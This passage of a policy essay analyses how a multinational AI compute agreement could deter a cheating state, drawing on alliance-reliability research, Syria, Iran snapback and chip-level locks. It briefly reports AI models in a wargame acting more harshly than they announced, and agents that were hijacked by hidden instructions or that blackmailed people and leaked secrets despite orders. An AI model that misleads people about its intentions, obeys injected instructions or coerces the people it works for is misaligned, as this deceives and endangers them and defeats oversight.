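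The four can avoid most of the problem by wording the schedule as a minimum. They could announce that an undeclared cluster will bring *at least* sanctions, and keep the right to do more. In the example, the minor breach then stops being worthwhile for State X if it believes the chance of a strike is only about 1.2%. But a schedule of minimums gives weaker assurance, because a state that makes an honest mistake with its paperwork cannot use it to find out the worst that could happen.

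A promised maximum may not reassure State X much anyway. An experiment by Levy and colleagues in 2015 suggested that voters punish leaders for entering a conflict they had promised to stay out of, as well as for backing out of a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), which had not been peer reviewed, repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. It again found a penalty for backing out, but people were no less supportive of a leader who entered a conflict after promising not to than of one who had been consistent. If that is right, voters in the four countries would not stop their governments from going beyond a response they had labelled diplomatic. State X would then have less reason to treat the label as either permission or protection from a stronger response.

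### Precise and vague commitments

A commitment can be precise about the trigger and vague about the response, or the other way round. NATO's founding treaty contains both kinds. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, and each member will take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The trigger is fairly definite, but the response could be anything from sending supplies to going to war. Under Article 4, the members will consult when any of them thinks its territory, independence or security is under threat. This response is definite and mild, but the trigger is a matter of opinion.

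Together the two articles work somewhat like a schedule of minimum responses. After Russian drones entered Poland's airspace in September 2025, Poland asked for consultations under Article 4, and within days NATO announced extra forces for its eastern flank. The treaty required only a meeting, but it did not prevent a military response. Members have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

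Article 5 is vague about how members must respond, which is a drawback for those who rely on it. Nieman and Gibler, in a guest post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, ask why the members most exposed to Russia doubted the guarantee even after Biden promised to "defend every inch of NATO territory". Poland increased its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons, and Latvia brought back compulsory military training. With a war next door, these governments might have rearmed whatever Article 5 said, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of its wording. It does show that an explicit promise from a president was not enough to reassure them.

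American policy on Taiwan is vaguer still. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* calls Taiwan a "quasi-ally", with close defence ties to the United States but no formal American commitment to defend it. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States considers any use of force against Taiwan to be of "grave concern" and leaves the president and Congress to decide how to respond. Defenders of this ambiguity argue that it restrains both China, which can't count on the United States staying out of a war, and Taiwan, which can't count on American help if it provokes one by declaring independence.

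This works by the same arithmetic as the 3% chance of a strike. War with the United States would be so damaging to China that even a moderate chance of it may deter an invasion. The possibility of war probably does less to deter small steps, such as a coastguard patrol slightly closer to the shore, because any one of them is very unlikely to bring war. An AI agreement that relied on ambiguity alone might likewise discourage a huge forbidden training run but not a string of late declarations.

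Some writers on AI security also favor ambiguity. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than twenty experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranks a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI systems first in importance. The strategy would combine a detailed, largely classified internal framework to guide the government's decisions with a short public statement that is "deliberately less specific".

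They still want credible commitments to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. They suggest that independent researchers work out how severe the response to different hostile acts should be, including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sabotage of infrastructure and coercion of staff. But they don't want the government to publish a fixed list that ties each act to a response, because the list might leave officials without a suitable option in an unforeseen case or push them into escalating. They also warn that publicly naming certain AI assets as strategic could advertise how valuable and vulnerable they are.

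A foreign government cannot be deterred by a response it doesn't know about, so the classified part of the proposal can affect deterrence only through how the United States behaves over time, or through leaks and private warnings. That may be acceptable for one country trying to deter thieves, but it suits an agreement among several states less well. The other three governments need to know what the fourth expects of them, and State X needs to know what it must avoid. These governments could share a confidential schedule among themselves and give State X a vaguer version, but State X has signed the same agreement and would probably want to see the full schedule.

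In *Crafting Commitment*, a dissertation on military alliances, Leppo treats precision as something states bargain over to manage their fears of abandonment, when an ally fails to help, and entrapment, when an ally drags its partner into an unwanted war. On this view, a state that fears abandonment might want the response spelled out, while one that fears entrapment might want narrow triggers. The signatories of an AI agreement could have both fears, which may be why vague texts are easier to sign.

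### How often allies keep specific promises

If precise commitments are more believable, states should keep them fairly often. Military alliances provide the longest record. Researchers usually take a list of wars, find the alliance treaties that applied to each, and check whether the allies did what they had promised.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time when judged by the specific terms of each treaty. Two early studies had found that allies honoured their commitments in only 27% and 23% of cases, according to Storm (2023) in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Leeds, Long and Mitchell suspected that researchers had been counting commitments that the treaties did not contain. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many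 do not require a state to fight at all.

Storm gives an example of what a close reading changes. Under the treaty that created the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, the United States had to defend its partners only against communist aggression. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1971, this treaty gave Washington no duty to defend Pakistan, so its failure to fight did not break that promise. (A separate agreement of 1959 did commit it to Pakistan's defence.)

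| Study | Period | Share of commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two early studies that Storm cites | Nineteenth and twentieth centuries | 27% and 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | About two-thirds |

*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and lowered the figure again, to 50%, with a sharp difference between earlier and later wars. A Cato Institute policy analysis (2023) puts the rates at 66% before the Second World War and 22% after it. For treaties that promise defence, Storm gives Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's overall rate as 41%. Most recently, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances tested in war. They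 also find lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but trace that result to a small number of closely related cases.

Storm's criticisms of these measurements matter for graded commitments. The studies count an alliance only when a war has broken out, so they leave out alliances that deter every attack. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's method tests only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% of those active before 1945. The studies also count a promise as kept only if the ally joins the war, which in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data means sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. An ally that only supplies weapons or sends warships as a warning is therefore counted as having broken its promise.

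That rule produces some strange results. On these data, the United States kept none of its alliance commitments after 1945. Storm narrows the American record to five relevant cases. One is the crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys, but this counts as a violation because the United States did not enter a war. Two more cases come from the Football War of 1969 between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. If the signatories of an AI agreement promised sanctions and then imposed them, a measure like this would still count their response as a violation.

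The rise from about 25% to 74.5% reflects a change in measurement. Leeds and colleagues compared the same sort of behaviour with what each treaty actually required, so fewer cases looked like violations. The rise doesn't prove that specific promises bind states more tightly, because states may make only the promises they already want to keep. The studies do support the claim that a rival who ignores the exact terms will underestimate how often allies do what they said.

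*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* examines military disputes that challengers began against members of defensive alliances, using recent shifts in military strength as a sign of how reliable an alliance seemed. Alliances that seemed less reliable deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes that occurred were less likely to escalate. For an AI agreement, this suggests that a firmly believed military response could mean fewer violations but a more dangerous crisis when one occurs.

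### Substituting a milder response

A leader who has threatened military force can "back up" to a milder policy, such as sanctions, instead of taking no action. Most earlier work on audience costs had compared leaders who carried out a threat with leaders who made one and then did nothing. In *Backing up, not backing down*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) uses an experiment to test whether the public punishes a partial retreat less than a complete one, and argues that it does.

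This both helps and harms a graded commitment. If leaders can replace the strike with sanctions at little political damage to themselves, State X should think both a strike and no response at all less likely. Suppose the four are certain to impose sanctions after the grave breach, worth 10, if they don't strike. The breach is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 to State X if they impose sanctions and −40 if they strike, so State X stays within the limit if it thinks a strike is more than 11% likely. Without sanctions, the strike had to be 20% likely. The milder option would therefore reduce deterrence only if it lowered State X's estimate of the chance of a strike below 11%.

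The other side can also make it easier to back down. *Untying hands* (2022) tested three ways a state might free an opponent from a public commitment: a counterthreat, a reassurance, and an appeal to norms. In experiments, these reduced both public disapproval of backing down and the perceived damage to the opponent's reputation. State X could use the same methods, perhaps by inviting inspectors at the last moment to give the four a respectable reason not to strike.

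#### The red line in Syria

President Obama similarly warned in August 2012 that it would change his calculations on Syria if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He spoke of enormous consequences without naming any. The threshold was just as vague, because "a whole bunch" didn't specify a quantity.

The following June, the White House concluded that Syria's government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising more help to the armed opposition. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed at least 1,429 people by the American government's count, though other counts were lower. Obama said he had decided on a military strike but would ask Congress to approve it first. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons,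 and in September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared had left the country.

The threat failed as deterrence, because the attack took place. It may have worked better as compellence. The prospect of air strikes seems to have helped persuade Syria to give up a stockpile so large that a few days of strikes would probably not have destroyed it. But the disarmament was incomplete. International investigators found that Syrian forces dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical, in 2014 and 2015, and the United States did not strike in response. After another sarin attack, in April 2017, President Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on the airbase involved.

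The sequence fits the account of slicing fairly well. The Syrian government carried out small attacks that drew mild responses before it carried out a large one, and it used chlorine after sarin had become too risky. But this does not show that a written schedule would have done better. A schedule that named aid to the opposition as the response to small attacks might only have confirmed to the government how much it could get away with. Clearer wording in 2012 also would not have changed the reluctance of Congress and the American public to go to war, which was part of Obama's difficulty.

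### A simulation with thirty options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional attacks, to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, without numbers to show which was more severe.

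The announcements were informative for low-level actions but misleading for more severe ones. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but its mid-level actions were harsher than announced in 70% of cases, and its high-level actions in 60%. Gemini matched its announcements only about half the time overall. Threats seldom produced restraint. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and posturing as well as the use of weapons. They de-escalated 18% of the time after the use of tactical nuclear weapons or anything more severe. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

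GPT-5.2's results resemble the outcome feared in the main objection to naming mild responses. In games without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents came to expect this, pushed harder, and beat it in all four such games against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply, often against opponents that still predicted restraint, and won six of eight.

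The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, so restraint meant losing territory. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn. An announcement therefore could not deter the other side's move that turn, whereas a schedule of responses is supposed to be known before anyone decides whether to cheat. An accident rule sometimes raised a nuclear action by up to three steps, and it produced both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war.

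Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He leaves crises with more than two parties to future work, so the simulation has no coalition like the four. The players had signed no agreement, had no triggers to check, and did not risk losing real voters or cities. Because no humans played the same game, there is no way to tell whether a 25% rate of de-escalation is unusually low or is what these rules encourage.

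## Automatic responses and forces placed in the way

State X doubts that the four will respond, largely because leaders can change their minds. A year after warning Syria, Obama still had to decide whether to act on his warning, and by then he had reasons to hesitate. State X would have less hope of avoiding a response if no leader among the four had to make that decision. The four could hand the response to a machine or a legal procedure. They could also station people where a violation would hurt them, so that their governments would find it hard to stay out.

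### Doomsday machines

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, imagined a fully automatic response in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His Doomsday Machine was a computer connected to sensors all over the United States and to a device that could destroy all human life. If the sensors registered, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device. An enemy could not hope that the president would lose his nerve. Kahn nevertheless rejected the machine because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed once, or the computer made a mistake, it would kill everyone.

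Schelling's alternative gives up only part of the control. A leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still make an accidental one more likely. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He pictured two climbers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can walk closer to the edge, where he might slip and pull the other down.

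*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a partly automatic launch system built by the Soviet Union. Once officers had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it would check whether it still had a link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

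The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system can hardly have deterred an American attack. It may instead have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning, because they knew that retaliation could follow even if they died.

### Testing automated threats

There is no record of real automated nuclear threats to study, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three preregistered experiments in the United Kingdom, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch for himself. In the other, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.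 In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

Each member of the public read one version, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The first experiment included a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the other two experiments because a real system might include an override.

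| Sample | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to back down | Belief that Russia might launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
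| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No difference: about 39% for both threats | Higher: support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points | No significant difference |

The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary one. The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but thought a launch no more likely, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and so were cautious. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive a retreat more easily if they could blame an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, automation works partly by giving the other side an excuse to back down, and it could do so without making the threat more believable.

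Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest". In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of participants supported crossing Putin's red line, whichever threat they had read. Suppose that an automatic strike raised State X's belief in a response by the same 12 points. A strike deters the grave breach if State X thinks it more than 20% likely, so a rise from 10% to 22% would be enough, but a rise from 3% to 15% would not.

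Participants also took for granted that the automated system existed, which a real government would have to prove. A government is very unlikely to show its launch software to rivals, who might find a weakness in it. And if automation gives a government an advantage, others have a reason to claim falsely that they have automated too. State X's doubts might then shift from whether the four would follow through to whether their automated system existed.

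A third group in the experiments read a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report in *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the article, that both explicit threats were more credible and more effective than the vague one. Naming the response may therefore explain some of the effect that people attribute to automation. The automated threat also had a drawback, as it increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament compared with the vague one.

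All of this evidence concerns a nuclear power trying to keep what it has seized, and the participants had only a few paragraphs of information. Nobody appears to have tested whether an automated penalty would discourage a government from secretly training an AI model.

### Why false alarms matter

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. If he had, the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation. A fully automatic system would have had no officer to judge whether the warning was real.

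An AI agreement could produce many false alarms, because a forbidden training run looks much like ordinary business. As an invented example, suppose the five states together run 2,400 checks a year on things such as power use and chip purchases. A check raises an alarm 1% of the time at an innocent site and 95% of the time at a guilty one. If only one check in the year concerns a real breach, the other 2,399 produce about 24 false alarms, while the breach produces 0.95 of a true alarm on average. Fewer than 4% of the alarms are true. Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms when breaches are rare enough.

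With 480 checks a year, a state that never broke the rules would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm set off a strike, State X would lose 39.7 on average by complying and 40.0 by cheating, using the earlier payoffs (cheating gains 10, and a strike cancels that gain and inflicts a further loss of 40). If there were no false alarms, it would lose nothing by complying and 37.5 on average by cheating. False alarms therefore reduce the advantage of complying from 37.5 to 0.3.

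Requiring two independent alarms about the same site before a strike would cut false alarms from 24 a year to about one every four years, though the system would catch 90% of breaches instead of 95%. Of the double alarms, 79% would be true, but the other 21% would send bombers to an innocent state. These figures assume that the two checks fail for different reasons. A large weather-forecasting centre buys many chips and uses a lot of power, so it could easily set off both.

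A ten-day pause in chip sales that ends once inspectors have looked inside the warehouse is much safer to automate. If a single alarm could trigger the pause, each state would still have about five false alarms a year and spend 48 days cut off, and everyone would soon lose patience. Requiring two alarms would reduce this to one ten-day pause about every twenty years.

The four could sensibly automate only the responses they can reverse after a mistake, such as suspending an export licence, freezing a payment or demanding an inspection. They need to be able to reverse the harm as well as the order. Restoring a cloud computing service after ten days, for example, does not undo the harm to patients of a hospital that depended on it.

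Reversible responses tend to be mild, and mild responses deter less. Automation can partly offset this by making them more certain. Suppose an alarm locks the chips in State X's warehouse in the middle of the run, which denies State X its gain of 10 and leaves it only 1 worse off than before. By the condition for responses that undo the gain, this deters State X if it thinks the lock is more than 91% likely. Leaders could seldom persuade anyone that they were that likely to act. Leaving aside the small losses from false alarms, an automatic lock that caught 95% of breaches would be enough, but one that waited for a double alarm, and so caught 90%, would fall just below the threshold.

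### Snapback

Diplomats have already built one automatic penalty of this reversible kind. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions. A permanent member of the Council can normally veto new sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran if it cheated. The negotiators got round this with a procedure known as *snapback*. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, sets out the steps:

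1. Any participant in the deal may notify the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions return.

A veto could therefore stop the relief but could not save it.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Up to that point the procedure had worked as its drafters intended, and neither Russia nor China could stop it.

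The process was automatic only in the middle, because a participant first had to decide to give notice. The three governments gave notice years after Iran had resumed prohibited activities, and even then they offered to postpone the deadline. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that in exchange they wanted Iran to resume talks with the United States, meet its inspection obligations and deal with its stock of highly enriched uranium. It is useful that a participant that can choose when to trigger the response can also bargain over it, but Iran still had to guess at other governments' resolve.

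Snapback also depended on governments to carry out the sanctions, and some have refused. Russia and China hold that the three European countries had no standing to trigger it, and that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the Council's resolution on the deal was due to expire. The Europeans and most of the Council say that the sanctions are in force. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can block it. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), by June 2026 the committee had apparently held no meetings since its supposed return, and Russia and China had opposed the eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel.

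The quarrel then spread to the Council's committees. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Council had not agreed who would lead any of them that year, the longest such delay in its history. In September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the expert panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain replied that the sanctions themselves were unaffected and still bound every UN member. The drafters had ensured that a veto could not stop sanctions from being restored, but it could still obstruct the bodies that were supposed to apply them.

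Snapback also worked only when enough states agreed on who was entitled to use it. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen Council members answered that the notice was invalid, and no sanctions returned, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*.

Snapback also shows that a penalty can be hard to lift even when the rules allow it. To lift the restored sanctions, the Council would need a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. An AI agreement that suspended chip sales automatically would need an equally definite rule for resuming them, such as a date on which the suspension ends unless inspectors confirm the breach.

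It is hard to say how well the threat of snapback deterred Iran. Davenport notes that Iran kept its commitments at first but eventually resumed prohibited work after the American withdrawal in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The United States had restored its own sanctions by then, so Iran was no longer getting much of what the deal had promised, and restoring UN sanctions would take less away. That looks more like a failure of assurance than a weakness of the automatic rule. When the rule operated, Iran said it would suspend an arrangement for resuming inspections that it had made less than three weeks earlier.

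### Deposits, locks and treaty-following agents

Technology might let an AI agreement work without depending on committees. Patell and Guest develop the idea of escrow, in which a state would forfeit valuable assets if it broke its promise. A state that got its deposit back on a fixed date could break its promise the next day, so they suggest using AI chips as a deposit that never has to be returned. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

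A powerful enough state might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack both the host and its main target at the same time. The power shift problem is harder to solve because a deposit large enough to allow for it may be more than any legislature would hand over today. If the host locked the chips first and destroyed them only after an investigation, it would keep most of the threat and could undo a mistake.

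In what Patell and Guest call *automatic degradation*, the penalty would not depend on a host. If a system detected that the United States had launched a first strike, it would lock or destroy important American assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. They cite snapback as a precedent, and the same question arises of whether anybody should be able to stop the process. An override might let a dominant state escape its punishment, but a false alarm could be disastrous if nobody could intervene. A rival would also gain from faking evidence of an attack, since the system would then disarm the United States. A lock that opened after a set period would limit the damage, but a short one might not deter a state that expected to win quickly. Patell and Guest describe these mechanisms as speculative and far outside what governments now consider.

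Chips could also enforce the limit on computation directly. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with an extra security processor. In a *verification-based* agreement, the processor would only help a state prove how it had used its chips, and other states would decide what to do about a violation. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips would block certain work, such as training a model above a set size unless it had passed safety tests. The chips would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large share of them, had signed the update with cryptographic keys.

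The ruleset would keep State X from leaving the agreement overnight, because State X could not rewrite the rules alone. It could start making chips without the extra processor, but that would take time, and the other states could react. Blocking the forbidden run also works better than any penalty, since State X never gets the model. But a chip cannot detect what somebody will do with the results of a computation, so the rules could cover only some dangers. Aarne and Petrie also describe a worrying failure in which State X secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips, then refuses to sign the update that would repair it. State X would then be the only state not bound by the rules.

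They also discuss a simpler lock, a licence that a chip needs to keep running. Each group of states could hold the licences for much of the other's computing power, mainly as leverage in negotiations. Renewing the licence restarts the chip, so the lock passes the reversibility test. But it would also let a government shut down a rival's computers over an unrelated dispute, so a state might accept it only if both sides were equally exposed.

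The last of these devices would act on software. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to obey their government except where an order would break a designated treaty. If State X told such an agent to hide a forbidden training run in its chip accounts, the agent would refuse. The proposal responds to the worry that an agent that obeyed only its government might break a treaty without an explicit order, and other states couldn't tell whether the government had wanted it to. The article also cites experiments in which machines went along with people's requests to cheat more often than other people did.

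A mistaken refusal does little lasting harm, because officials can do the task themselves or ask for a ruling on what the treaty means. The idea's weakness is that officials can also do forbidden tasks themselves, or use an agent without the restriction. Current agents are also far from reliable, by the article's own account. Attackers can hijack them with hidden instructions, and in tests some agents have blackmailed people or leaked secrets despite direct commands not to.

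### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have said they will not automate some military decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have also made public commitments of some kind, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Russia has not. The understanding Bessent described in November 2026 is broader, covering military decisions in general.

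An agreement that automatically launched a strike if State X violated it would contradict that understanding. Automatically suspending an export licence or locking the chips in a civilian data centre would not. A kill switch for military data centres is a less clear case, and the understanding has no written text to consult for a definition.

The statements also don't specify how much a human has to do. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds is at least formally involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Researchers call this tendency to trust computers too much *automation bias*, and it could lead a future officer in Petrov's position to believe a false alarm.

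Schwartz and Horowitz would like more nuclear powers to sign a binding ban on automated launch and write it into their own laws. They accept that verifying compliance would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible. They also suggest that states announce in advance that they will impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any government caught building such a system. This would be a tripwire against automation itself, although states would have very poor means of detecting a violation.

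### Troops as a tripwire

A tripwire force leaves the decision with leaders but tries to make inaction unbearable. The classic example is West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany during the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied troops in all, could do against the Soviet forces around them. He answered, "Bluntly, they can die," and said they would do so in a way that made it impossible for the matter to end there.

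Placing forces in an attacker's way is another form of tying hands. It works only if the deaths of those forces would make inaction too damaging for a government that would otherwise have given way.

In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that small forces usually fail to deter attacks, because the deaths of a few soldiers may not bring their country into a war and a small force can't stop an attacker from quickly taking what it wants. The defender then has to choose between accepting the loss and fighting a much harder war to reverse it. Larger forces are more promising because they reduce the attacker's chances of a quick victory, whatever the public feels about casualties.

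Some historical cases lend some support to doubts about tripwire forces. About 500 American military advisers were in South Korea in June 1950, and North Korea invaded anyway. The United States went to war, but probably not because the advisers were in danger. In October 1983, a bombing in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and the remaining Marines left Lebanon within months. In April 1994, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. The deaths in Lebanon and Rwanda did not force either government to fight, though the comparison is loose because those troops were keeping the peace in civil wars rather than guarding an ally.

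The Soviet Union never attacked the garrison in Berlin, which makes it look like the best example of a tripwire working. But the United States also had more than 200,000 troops in West Germany and a large nuclear arsenal, so nobody can say whether the garrison's 7,000 troops would have deterred an attack on their own.

In *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward used survey experiments to test whether the deaths of American troops would make Americans more willing to go to war, and found little support for the idea. A president might still respond to an attack on a garrison to protect the country's reputation, or because the armed forces demand it, and a survey can't capture that. But the usual account of how tripwires work depends heavily on public outrage.

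Small forces may also fail to convince the allies they are supposed to protect. In *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022), Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg concluded that allies care about military capability as well as signs of resolve, so a token force reassures them less than one that could actually fight. Tripwire forces are therefore a poor choice for a government that wants to reassure an ally without committing much.

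Estonia, where Schwartz and Horowitz set their experiments, hosts a NATO force led by Britain. The experiments varied only the kind of threat that Putin made, so they can't show how the deaths of British soldiers there would have affected support for fighting back. A study that varied both the threat and the British deaths would be valuable, because Russia's machine would discourage the response that the casualties were meant to ensure.

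### Inspectors in data centres

The four might hope for a similar effect from inspectors who worked permanently inside State X's data centres. Like soldiers in a garrison, the inspectors would be citizens of the other states, living where a violation would take place. State X would have to act against them or deceive them before beginning a forbidden run.

But State X could keep them out without hurting them, by cancelling their visas or by locking a door and citing fire regulations. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards and tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody attacked it. In September 2026, Britain's ambassador told the Security Council that Iran had not given inspectors access to nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*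 (2026). However, Davenport reported in October 2025 that inspectors had been able to visit two reactors that the June strikes had not targeted. An expulsion makes the news, but it does not put a government under the kind of pressure to respond that Schelling expected from a massacre.

Inspectors in State X's data centre would also be in the path of the four's own air strike, whereas soldiers in Berlin were in the path of a Soviet attack. Their presence would make it harder for the four to carry out the most severe response in the schedule, and State X might find reasons to keep them there in a crisis. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage after NATO air strikes and chained some of them to likely targets. The UN withdrew its weapons inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft began bombing. Pulling inspectors out of a data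 centre would likewise warn State X of a strike, and might give it enough time to copy the model elsewhere.

Inspectors can observe, which soldiers in a garrison mostly can't. They can confirm to the four that the warehouse really is used to forecast the weather, which reduces false alarms and gives State X some of the assurance it needs. The four can also easily tell when inspectors are absent, because a government knows whether its own people were allowed into a building. If chip licences lapsed ten days after State X turned inspectors away, and resumed when it let them back in, the four could respond without proving that a forbidden run had taken place and without anyone having been killed.

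## Choosing a trigger that other parties can check

A refused inspection makes a convenient trigger, but State X might turn inspectors away to protect a trade secret, or welcome them everywhere except in a building they have never heard of. The agreement also needs triggers closer to the forbidden training run itself. A good one would meet four tests:

- Only the forbidden act sets it off.
- The other parties see it while they can still do something useful.
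- The violator can't easily hide it, and nobody else can easily fake it.
- Everyone reads the evidence in the same way.

The tests conflict. If the four wait for proof that State X has finished a forbidden model, they will seldom accuse an innocent state, but they will be too late to stop the training run. Responding to any large purchase of chips would give them plenty of time, but they would often accuse states that bought the chips for harmless uses, such as weather forecasting.

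Western governments faced a similar choice over Iran. Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's red line, that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, with Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's, that it must not have the capability to make one. They trace the difference to an assumption behind Netanyahu's position, that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, is essentially the same as a bomb. Drawing the line early gives more warning, but only makes sense if the remaining steps are easy. A limit on computation is also an early line, since it treats a large training run as practically equivalent to a dangerous model.

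### How states get round red lines

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one side looks for gains it can take without crossing the other's red lines. It often takes them by *fait accompli*, seizing what it wants and leaving the other side to accept the loss or start a fight. Altman argues that four weaknesses in a red line invite this tactic.

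| Weakness | What it means | How State X could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Acts just over the line are much like acts just under it | Exceed the limit by 5%, then by 10%, since neither seems worth a crisis |
| Imprecise | The parties can disagree about where the line is | Leave out of its total the computation that produced the training data |
| Incomplete | Another route leads to the same end | Improve a model that somebody else has already trained |
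| Unverifiable | Others can't tell whether anyone has crossed it | Train in an undeclared warehouse |

In September 2012, Netanyahu drew a red line across a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations. The line marked the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make its first weapon with a little more work. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of the uranium into a less convenient form. Meanwhile, it installed more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which shortened the time it would need to build a bomb without crossing the line.

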